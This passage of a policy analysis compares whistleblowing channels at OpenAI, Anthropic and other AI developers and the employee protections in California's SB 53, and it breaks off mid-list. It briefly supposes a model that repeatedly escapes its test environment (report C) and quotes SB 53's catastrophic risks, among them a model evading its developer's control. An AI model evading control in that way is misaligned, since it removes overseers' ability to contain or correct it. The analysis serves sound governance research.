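The clause does not extend to journalists or independent safety organisations. OpenAI has since opened a more controlled route to some outsiders. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover discussions with employees, so staff can presumably tell these assessors some things that it would be misconduct to tell another outside group.

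An appendix adds terms for the European Union, Ireland, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU terms are the most generous. Where EU law requires it, they extend protection to former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and other groups. Under these terms, OpenAI also promises not to disclose a reporter's identity, or details that could reveal it, to anyone but authorised staff unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires it. The rest of the policy has no such consent rule. Under the Emirati terms, OpenAI may have to identify a reporter to the government during an official investigation.

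The EU terms also state that the law may protect public disclosure if the company or an authority has failed to act in time, or if the person reporting reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest or that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Irish terms add actions that endanger health or safety to the list of reportable wrongdoing. If the person who wrote report C worked in Dublin, she would have at least an argument for going to the press about an imminent danger, but the policy gives her no such argument in San Francisco.

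### What changed from 2024

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for questions | Legal | Compliance |
| AI safety | One category of concern, limited to violations of law or company policy | A separate kind of report that needs no violation |
| Acknowledgement of receipt | No stated time | Within 2 business days as an aim, for misconduct |
| Feedback | At OpenAI's discretion, to reporters who gave their name | Misconduct: an update within 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends |
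| Anonymous reporters | Ban on seeking out their identity | No such ban, but OpenAI says it cannot access identifying metadata |
| Outside authorities | Agencies | Agencies and legislatures, with no prior notice to OpenAI |

The new version improves the handling of Report C most. In 2024 its author would have had no violation to report, so her report would have counted as a concern about a business or policy decision, a category that explicitly included product launches. OpenAI referred such concerns to the teams responsible for the subject, which for a launch could mean the people who wanted to go ahead with it. Now Compliance tracks the concern and can take it to the board committee.

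The change is less clearly an improvement for report A. The 2024 list covered violations of company policy on AI safety without requiring intent, while the 2026 policy treats an unintentional breach as a safety concern with no formal investigation. But in 2024 OpenAI promised to investigate violations of law, regulation or its Employee Handbook, and did not say whether a breach of the Preparedness Framework would count. It is therefore unclear whether the engineer has lost a promised investigation.

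AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way. In its preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new text at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the central role of Compliance, because the legal department's main duty is to protect the company. It also praised the separate category for AI safety and the new response times, and called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published.

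AIWI gives OpenAI too much credit for the response times, presenting them as a general improvement in communication with whistleblowers when they appear only in the misconduct procedure. Someone who raises an AI Safety Concern could still wait indefinitely for a response without OpenAI missing a deadline.

Its list of remaining problems is more persuasive. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal, and outsiders cannot tell how independent Compliance is from executives, Legal and HR. OpenAI does not commit to publishing figures on how many reports it receives or how it resolves them, and it does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. This privilege keeps communications between a client and its lawyers confidential, so a reporter who later sued for retaliation might be unable to see evidence that would help her.

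AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. In support, it cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to an agency, because if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if the risk is the same. Legal advice is still worth having, since whether a statute protects the reporter can depend on who receives the report. By October, AIWI's co-leader Karl Koch was more critical of OpenAI. He and two co-authors argued that under voluntary self-policing, any frontier AI company shares only what it wants to.

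### Monthly updates

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give monthly updates to people who report through the anonymous channel that the law requires, but OpenAI's policy does not commit to monthly updates. Its 30-day update for misconduct reports would meet the requirement for the first month at most. A warning about a catastrophic danger would often be an AI Safety Concern, and the policy does not commit to an update on those by any particular date. AIWI also noticed that the monthly updates were missing, and it could not find three other SB 53 commitments in the policy: quarterly reports to officers and directors, annual notices to employees, and a separate escalation process for cases that involve senior leaders.

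OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53's requirements and announced it on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers risk assessment, security and the handling of safety incidents. It mentions "employee escalation" as one way the company may discover an incident, alongside automated monitoring and user feedback, but contains nothing about an anonymous channel or updates to the person who reported.

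OpenAI may still be complying, since it could be sending monthly updates under an unpublished internal procedure, a possibility AIWI allows for. But an engineer deciding whether to use the Integrity Line cannot learn from either document that she should expect monthly updates. If a month passed without one, she might mistake a possible breach of state law for an ordinary delay.

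## Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

The only reporting policy Anthropic has published covers noncompliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whereas OpenAI's single policy covers everything from financial misconduct to dangerous models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that violations of law and misconduct unrelated to the RSP are covered by other internal policies, which Anthropic had not made public.

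What staff can report therefore depends on what the RSP contains, and Anthropic has changed both the RSP and the reporting policy. It published the reporting policy in December 2025, when version 2.2 of the RSP was in force. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that version with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It also revised the reporting policy for its staff that month, posted the revision publicly on 24 March, and had listed no later revision by 26 May. Anthropic has changed the RSP four more times since the rewrite, and version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a service that tracks company policies, lists a newer copy captured on 21 October, so Anthropic may have changed the RSP again.

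### How staff use the channel

The formal reporting channel is older than the published policy. In 2024 an Anthropic employee said in an online discussion that they would probably report a breach of the RSP by posting in whichever Slack channel seemed right, usually one open to the whole company, rather than using the formal channel. Colleagues occasionally did this when they wanted to check something.

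To report formally, the employee had to search the company's internal links for the policy, which was then two pages long. The policy led to an anonymous reporting platform run by an outside company. Anyone with the link could open the platform, even from a home computer or after leaving Anthropic. Someone making a report could upload documents and got a random password for logging in later to exchange messages.

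The employee said they trusted Anthropic's leaders, so the account is a better guide to how the channel works than to how it feels to someone who distrusts them. The employee also admitted that when a report's content reveals who wrote it, Anthropic can offer little protection beyond its promise not to retaliate.

Under the revised policy, staff can report formally by email or through the anonymous hotline, which AIWI identifies as a NAVEX product. They can also make an informal inquiry about a possible violation, which does not trigger an investigation. Much of the RSP depends on judgement, so an inquiry lets an engineer who is unsure whether a decision broke it ask without accusing anyone. But Anthropic's promises to document reports and tell the board about them presumably do not cover inquiries. If the engineer who wrote report A asked informally and got a reassuring answer, there might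 be no record of her question. Since she has logs, she should make clear that she is filing a formal report.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the RSP. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The company's Integrity and Compliance team is also involved.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a conflict of interest in handling reports of breaches, because the officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and makes judgement calls on what the policy means. If an engineer reported that a release breached the policy, the report would probably reach the person who had approved that release. The officer could then dismiss the report by reading the rule narrowly.

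In 2024, someone who distrusted the officer could report to the board instead. The board member responsible for such reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Someone in the online discussion pointed out that an employee with a complaint about the chief executive would have to take it to his sister. The Anthropic employee agreed that this could be uncomfortable and offered to suggest adding another board member. According to AIWI, the policy published in December 2025 still directed reports about the officer to the president.

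Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2026 revision, gave staff more choice over who receives their reports. They can choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and the reporting policy lets them name another senior recipient. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. No similar rule covers reports about the chief executive, who makes the final decision with the officer on whether Anthropic has assessed its risks adequately. An executive independent of the officer may still work for the chief executive. If Daniela Amodei still sits on the board, a report sent to her would satisfy the rule about board members.

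### What Anthropic promises to do with a report

The RSP itself contains the main promises about reports. The table compares the version in force when Anthropic first published its reporting policy with version 3.4.

| | RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | RSP 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of report | Anonymous | Anonymous or identified |
| Investigation | Anthropic tracks and investigates reports | Anthropic investigates promptly and documents the report and its findings |
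| Regular news to the board | Substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on reports, substantiated or not |
| Urgent news to the board | Noncompliance that poses a material risk | Substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk |
| News to the public | Periodic information on internal reports | Anthropic "may" announce a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |
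| Concerns that are not breaches | Pathways for any issue related to the RSP, including the overall risk of a model | No equivalent |

The quarterly updates to the board are the best part of the policy's new text. Anthropic's directors should hear even about reports that the investigators rejected, so an officer who wrongly dismissed a report could not also keep it from the board. OpenAI says only that it may notify a board committee of serious allegations.

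The promise of urgent notice applies only once Anthropic has substantiated the report, which makes it less useful. If the engineer files report A the day after the release and the investigation takes ten weeks, the directors might not learn until the next quarterly update that an untested model was on the market. Anthropic could remove that delay by telling the board about any serious allegation as soon as it arrives.

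The policy gives reporters few assurances about how their reports will be handled. The only time limit on the investigation is the word "promptly," and Anthropic sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or telling the reporter the outcome. OpenAI, by comparison, aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. The hotline lets Anthropic's investigators write to an anonymous reporter but does not require them to. California law requires monthly updates for some reports about catastrophic risk, so some reporters may be entitled to more than the policy offers.

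In the RSP, Anthropic promises to protect reporters from retaliation but leaves the definition of good faith and the list of retaliatory acts to the reporting policy. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave them free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. OpenAI's secret exit agreements of 2024 would have broken both rules. Anthropic's promise does not cover confidentiality agreements.

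### Running the three reports through it

Report A alleges that the company broke a promise in its safety framework and offers logs as proof. Anthropic would have to investigate if the RSP contained that promise, but version 3.4 does not explicitly promise to test every model for biological weapons risk before release. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the evidence about each model it covers and whether the benefits justify the risks. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The engineer would have to argue that the missing test made one of these documents late, incomplete or misleading.

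The promise she has in mind might instead be in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which sets out how the company evaluates models for biological and other severe risks. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic calls this document its compliance framework for SB 53 and the RSP its voluntary policy. Skipping a test promised only in the compliance framework would not by itself breach the RSP, so a report about it would presumably belong under Anthropic's separate Safety and Compliance Reporting policy. Little is publicly known about that policy beyond its name and broad purpose, so an outsider cannot tell whether report A would get a faster or slower answer there. The engineer would do well to cite both frameworks, so that the recipient cannot set her report aside for naming the wrong one.

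It is less clear whether Anthropic's policy covers Report B, which comes from a self-employed red-teamer. The RSP opens the channel to "staff", and the reporting policy is written for employees and board members. AIWI thought the policy also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models, but could not establish how far it extended to them or to the wider workforce. The red-teamer could probably file a report, since in 2024 anyone with the link could open the platform, but he could not be sure that the promise against retaliation covered him. OpenAI's policy names people who provide services to the company, so on paper it would protect him more clearly.

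Report C would probably fall outside the channel, because its author says she knows of no rule that anyone has broken and because the harm she fears may not be severe enough. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack on a hospital's computers could kill many people without coming close to that. The compliance framework fits her concern better because it covers offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control.

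A year earlier, she would have had a clearer way to raise her concern. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic promised to establish pathways for raising any issue related to the RSP, including "the overall risk levels of our models". Version 3.0 has no such promise. Anthropic may still offer something similar in practice. Its Transparency Hub mentions a forum where employees can share concerns and suggest safety improvements, and an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services. But the forum is a weak substitute if nobody has to investigate what she posts there. At OpenAI, Compliance would at least have to review her concern with technical experts.

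Report C could become reportable later if Anthropic released the model and published a Risk Report that left out her results. She could then allege that Anthropic had broken its promise to document the evaluation evidence candidly, but customers would already be using the model.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

AIWI first commented on the policy on 18 December 2025, shortly after Anthropic published the original version. It welcomed the publication but called the policy incomplete, and found it confusing that staff had to work out how the policy related to several unpublished ones. It was most impressed by Anthropic's commitment to "measure and verify compliance" with the policy through monitoring and reviews, which it said no other frontier developer had made publicly. It also said it did not know what Anthropic would measure or how.

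AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, because Anthropic was under some outside pressure. SB 53 had become law in September, and its requirement for an anonymous channel was about to take effect. AIWI had also been campaigning publicly since July to get AI companies to publish their policies. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their reporting policies, though, so Anthropic did more than the law required.

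AIWI hoped that Anthropic would publish the number and outcomes of the reports it receives. Anthropic had already shared some information about the channel's use informally during a review of the RSP with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to give the public periodic information on internal reports of noncompliance. It dropped that promise from the RSP two months after AIWI's assessment. Anthropic could still publish the figures, and the annual outside review of its compliance with the RSP's main procedures might cover the channel.

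AIWI's most important question was which law Anthropic had in mind when it told staff, in the reporting policy, that it considers internal reports of RSP noncompliance legally protected from retaliation. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports of suspected violations of law, but the RSP is voluntary. SB 53 gives legal force to a developer's published framework, but Anthropic has designated its compliance framework for that purpose rather than the RSP. An employee dismissed for reporting a breach of the RSP alone might therefore have no protection under any whistleblower statute. She could cite Anthropic's statement that such reports are protected, but a court would decide for itself what the statute covers.

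Anthropic does not appear to have answered AIWI's questions publicly. When it announced the revised policy, Anthropic mentioned wider reporting channels, the new route for informal inquiries and alignment with version 3.0, but did not say exactly who is covered or which law protects them.

### What the 2026 rewrite did to the channel

One weakness of a channel for reporting breaches of a voluntary framework is that the company can rewrite the framework. Once it removes a promise, staff can no longer report it for breaking that promise. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy is a far-reaching example of such a rewrite.

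Anthropic's central promise used to be about its own conduct. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, states that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 of the policy still required Anthropic to withdraw a model from use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the model needed stronger safeguards and temporary measures could not make up the difference. Anthropic also had to pause the training of comparable models until its security was good enough, so an engineer who saw training continue anyway had a clear breach to report.

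Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) also introduced a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals "rather than being hard commitments".

For a model that could replace the world's few leading specialists in designing new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights against well-funded attackers, probably at about the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and apply them to more uses of the model. If an engineer proved that Anthropic's security fell well short of the recommended level, she would have shown that the company was not following its own advice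 to the industry, but this would not count as noncompliance.

The rewrite also created new kinds of violation to report. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports on schedule and disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes in them. It also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect some of the company's directors, when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by competitors' models. An Anthropic employee who defended the rewrite online said that serious violations would still include going ahead on that argument without both approvals, knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report, hiding too much from outside reviewers, and retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance.

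Some of these duties are easier to check than the old ones. For example, checking whether the trust approved a report doesn't require settling a scientific dispute. But most of them concern how Anthropic makes and explains its decisions, so an engineer can report it as a breach if the company misdescribes a dangerous model, but often not if the company releases one.

An employee may need to read the full text of a Risk Report to notice that it is misleading. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic gave unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Since July, it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic reasonably argues that some of the material is too sensitive to share across a growing company. But the change means fewer people can notice an error in the redacted parts, which makes it easier to guess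 who reported one anonymously.

Many of the remaining duties also begin only when Anthropic itself decides that a condition holds. For example, it promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In July the company clarified that faster progress due to AI would not count towards that threshold if other factors had slowed progress by as much. An engineer who disagreed would be disputing a definition with the management that wrote it. Version 2.2 gave her a stronger position, because it required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below a threshold or else treat it as having crossed.

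Anthropic defends the change by saying that some of the safeguards it would have needed for future models may be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have kept its promise by defining those safeguards so weakly that it was sure to comply, but it considered that contrary to the spirit of the RSP. This is a fair point about the reporting channel too, because the right to report breaches doesn't help staff if the rule is too weak to be broken. The old promise was also less firm than it looked, because version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

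Others saw the rewrite itself as a breach. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The employee who defended the rewrite replied to similar criticism that changing a policy and violating it are completely different actions. For the purposes of the reporting channel, the employee is right. The board can approve changes to the RSP after consulting the trust, and a change made that way complies with the RSP no matter how much it weakens the policy. Staff could report Anthropic for skipping the board's approval or hiding the new text from the public, but not for deciding that it no longer wanted to be bound by a commitment.

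## Other developers' unpublished policies, and whether staff use and trust internal channels

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only large AI developers known to have published a whistleblowing policy. Most of what outsiders know about the others comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the two editions before it. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers on safety twice a year. It sends them a questionnaire with 16 questions about whistleblowing, most of them multiple choice. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no public whistleblowing policy when the institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and none appears to have published one since.

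The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire is voluntary. In July 2025, only OpenAI and xAI answered its questions about whistleblowing. Google DeepMind and Anthropic answered them in November. In 2026, Meta answered for the first time, Google reported no changes, and xAI did not reply. Z.ai, the Chinese developer previously called Zhipu AI, skipped the whistleblowing questions all three times.

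### What each developer has disclosed

Google DeepMind belongs to Google. In its public code of conduct, Google tells employees and its extended workforce where to raise concerns and promises not to retaliate. In November 2025 Google told the Future of Life Institute that this code was its public whistleblowing policy and that it also had several internal ones. The institute still listed Google DeepMind among the developers without a public policy.

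Google says its internal rules cover violations of law and of its safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, misleading statements to outsiders about its AI, and credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. It also says staff can report anonymously and choose between several recipients, including a board member, a dedicated ethics officer and an outside third party. Contractors and former employees are protected too, but have fewer channels. If this is accurate, Google would accept the engineer's report about the skipped weapons test (report A), the same report from a self-employed red-teamer (report B) and the warning about a model that keeps escaping from its test environment (report C).

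Google also appears to have chosen the most generous answer on timing, under which a company acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, the reporter may escalate to someone above the investigators or to a regulator. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that much in its published policy.

Only Meta's staff can read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but its public code of conduct summarises the rules. In 2026 Meta told the institute that it was also writing an AI risk protocol that will let employees report breaches of its safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from catastrophic risk. Report A would qualify if Meta had promised the missing test in its framework. Report C might not qualify, because its author cannot say how many people the model would hurt.

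Meta says employees will be able to use this protocol anonymously. But every report will go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer was forcing through an unsafe release would therefore go to the Chief AI Officer. The institute gave Meta no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

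Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach of the arbitration ruling, and her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either. Meta's treatment of her may matter more to its staff than the text of a new protocol. The institute thinks Meta's policy is reasonable on paper but that enforcing the agreement undermines it.

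xAI's answers changed so much between July and November 2025 that it must have rewritten its policy or filled in one of the questionnaires wrongly. In July it said that its HR department ran the channel, needed management's approval to start an investigation and did not accept anonymous reports. In November it said that its compliance or legal department was in charge, could investigate senior managers without approval and accepted anonymous reports, though xAI specified no technical measures to hide the sender's identity.

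Meanwhile, xAI narrowed the range of reportable concerns. In July it included credible safety concerns that broke no rule, but in November it listed only violations of law. Report C would therefore have been covered in July, when the department needed management's permission to investigate, but not in November, when it no longer needed permission. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's rules may now apply instead.

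Much less is known about the remaining developers. The French company Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for "users" to report problems or suspected fraud, but it is unclear whether "users" includes the people who build its models. The institute found no information from DeepSeek or Z.ai about whistleblowing. It also found no public record of retaliation at either company, but outsiders would probably not hear about it.

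Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations of law or company policy to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager. Three months later it fired her too, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation. The case did not involve AI, but an Alibaba engineer would have good reason to consider it when deciding whether to trust the code.

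### How the institute graded them

The institute scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as anonymous reporting, protection of contractors and the right to appeal. It took most of these from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive, and added some on AI safety. It gives no points where it has no information. The scores from July 2026 are below.

| Developer | Score out of 10 | Main evidence |
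|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Survey answers and harassment policy |
| xAI | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| Mistral | 0.5 | Statement on its website |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0.0 | None |

Google's score deserves the most suspicion because the Future of Life Institute had to rely on what Google told it. The institute asked whether each company's policy protects staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all chose the strongest answer, "broadly protected" under every listed condition. But OpenAI's published policy protects reports to public authorities and does not mention journalists. For protecting public disclosure, the institute gave OpenAI 5 points, Anthropic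 none and Google 10. Presumably it marked down OpenAI and Anthropic because it could read their policies and took Google at its word, which would mean Google gained points by keeping its policy private.

Some scores also look wrong. OpenAI got no points for anonymous two-way communication, even though its Integrity Line allows it. Google got no points for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it appears to have told the institute that it does. The gap between Google and xAI is probably real, but the differences among the top three are too small to mean much.

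Seven outside experts also graded each developer's overall governance, using the whistleblowing evidence and information about company structure. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed.

### The campaign for publication

On 30 July 2025 AIWI, the non-profit that reviewed the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (AIWI, 2025) reports more than 30 backers, including Transparency International and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The Future of Life Institute also signed, as did Stuart Russell, one of the seven experts who grade developers for the index. The index and the campaign are therefore not independent sources for the view that developers should publish their policies.

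AIWI distinguishes two levels of openness. Level 1 requires a company to publish its whole policy, including who is protected, how investigations work, how long they take, and whether the promises are legally enforceable. Level 2 also requires it to publish evidence of how the channel performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, the share that were anonymous, and how many people left the company after reporting. AIWI asks every developer to meet at least Level 1.

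The main argument for publishing policies is that outsiders cannot otherwise tell a good channel from a bad one. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands found large differences in quality and ranked Google in the bottom three. That seems to conflict with Google's high score from the Future of Life Institute, and readers could resolve the conflict by reading Google's policy if it were published. Publication would also help people with job offers from two developers compare their protections, and help contractors check whether a policy covers them before they sign.

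AIWI adds that publishing a whistleblowing policy does not put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because the policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. It points to companies in other industries that already publish theirs, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% also published statistics on their cases.

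The institute invites companies to explain why they keep a policy private, but developers have said little in reply. xAI wrote in July 2025 only that the policy applied to its own employees. Meta answered that all its staff can read the policy and that its code of conduct summarises it. Google has given no reason. According to Transformer, executives fear that they could lose trade secrets and that their companies could become unmanageable. These may be reasons to limit what staff can disclose, but they do not explain why the limits should be secret.

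A more plausible reason is that a published promise is easier to hold against the company. Critics or a dismissed employee's lawyer could use it to show that the company had broken its word. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

### Whether AI staff know and trust their channels

Publishing a policy achieves little if staff do not read it or are afraid to use it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and concluded that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. In an anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channel, rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically found out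 when someone attended training on the subject.

This is weak evidence. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, which companies they worked for or how large "a large share" is. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues, and AIWI was using the findings to argue for its campaign. The interviews also took place before OpenAI rewrote its policy and Anthropic published one. Still, the interviews show that some staff distrust these channels, and the remark about training is specific enough for a company to check against its own system.

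AIWI has since opened a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. AIWI asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. To keep out impostors, it recruits through selected routes and asks about details only an insider would know. AIWI had published no results by June 2026.

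The new survey will probably be better than the old one, but its design limits what it can show. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare or rank companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but the results may not show whether staff at OpenAI, which has a long public policy, trust their channel more than staff at xAI trust theirs. AIWI's privacy promises are also slightly inconsistent, which a nervous employee might well notice. It advertises "no metadata collection", but elsewhere says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to spot fake responses.

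The developers could produce much better data themselves, because a company can survey all its staff instead of relying on volunteers. The Future of Life Institute's idea of good practice includes an anonymised staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute gave all nine developers zero for measuring and reporting how well their channels work.

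### Evidence from other industries

AIWI has so little data from AI developers that it relies heavily on research about other companies. The most useful is a study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms with more internal reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts, even though more reports could have meant more wrongdoing.

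One explanation is that an active channel lets managers fix problems before they reach a court. Another is that well-run firms have both staff who speak up and fewer scandals, in which case setting up a hotline at a badly run firm might change little. The study shows only an association, so it can't establish which explanation is right. It also measures success by fines and lawsuits, which suits fraud or discrimination better than AI safety. If a developer released a dangerously flawed model without breaking the law, there might be no fine or lawsuit to count.

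The study does give a reason not to read a low number of reports as good news. A developer that received no safety reports all year may have had no problems, or its staff may have been afraid to report them. AIWI makes the same point, and so asks for satisfaction rates and retaliation complaints as well as the number of reports.

Some of the other evidence comes from vendors of reporting systems, which gain if companies conclude that they need better channels. AIWI cites research by NAVEX, whose hotline Anthropic uses, for the claim that employees in many industries do not know that their company has a channel. It also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, another vendor, in which a third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. The EQS figure relies on companies' estimates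 of their own losses, which cannot account for damage they never discovered.

None of the nine developers in the index is known to publish even a total number of whistleblowing complaints. The institute does not grade Microsoft, however, and names it among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. These are unlikely to reveal much about AI safety, since most of Microsoft's staff do not develop AI models and a company-wide total would mix complaints from those who do with complaints from everyone else.

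The evidence is better on the order in which people report. According to the SEC's annual report for 2021, as cited by AIWI, three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received its awards had raised the problem inside their organisation before going to the SEC. But the figure does not measure how often internal channels fail, because it leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem and those who gave up after being ignored. Staff at AI developers may also behave differently, since no agency pays awards for a warning like report C.

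The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit that backs AIWI's campaign, thinks many employees should not report internally first. AIWI quotes its advice to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by a legal department. To follow that advice, an employee needs to know who will receive her report. At xAI in November 2025, the internal recipients were managers, HR and the general counsel.

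## California's SB 53: who is protected, and for reporting what

Staff who distrust their employer's reporting channel need legal protection when they take a concern elsewhere. California's SB 53, a law written for the AI industry, has protected some employees of AI developers since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about severe risks. It also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code, which protect certain employees who report that a developer has broken those rules or is endangering the public. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

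The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but some of the other duties apply only to large ones, so some breaches can be reported only by staff at large developers.

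### Danger without a breach of law

Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee" who reports that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for developers. It also protects her if she reports that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger", even if the developer has broken no law. In both cases, she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the violation or danger.

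The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is meant to close a gap in section 1102.5. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, quotes the bill's sponsors, who argued that a safety hazard in an established industry probably breaks some law, whereas AI was almost unregulated.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

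- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something in the same way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A risk does not count if it comes from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model played no material part. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

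The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk covers more models than the definition in the Business and Professions Code. The duties to publish and report concern frontier models, which are those above the computing threshold, but an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from any foundation model the developer works on. For example, she could report that a smaller model had turned out to be good at designing pathogens.

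### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The Labor Code recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
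- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
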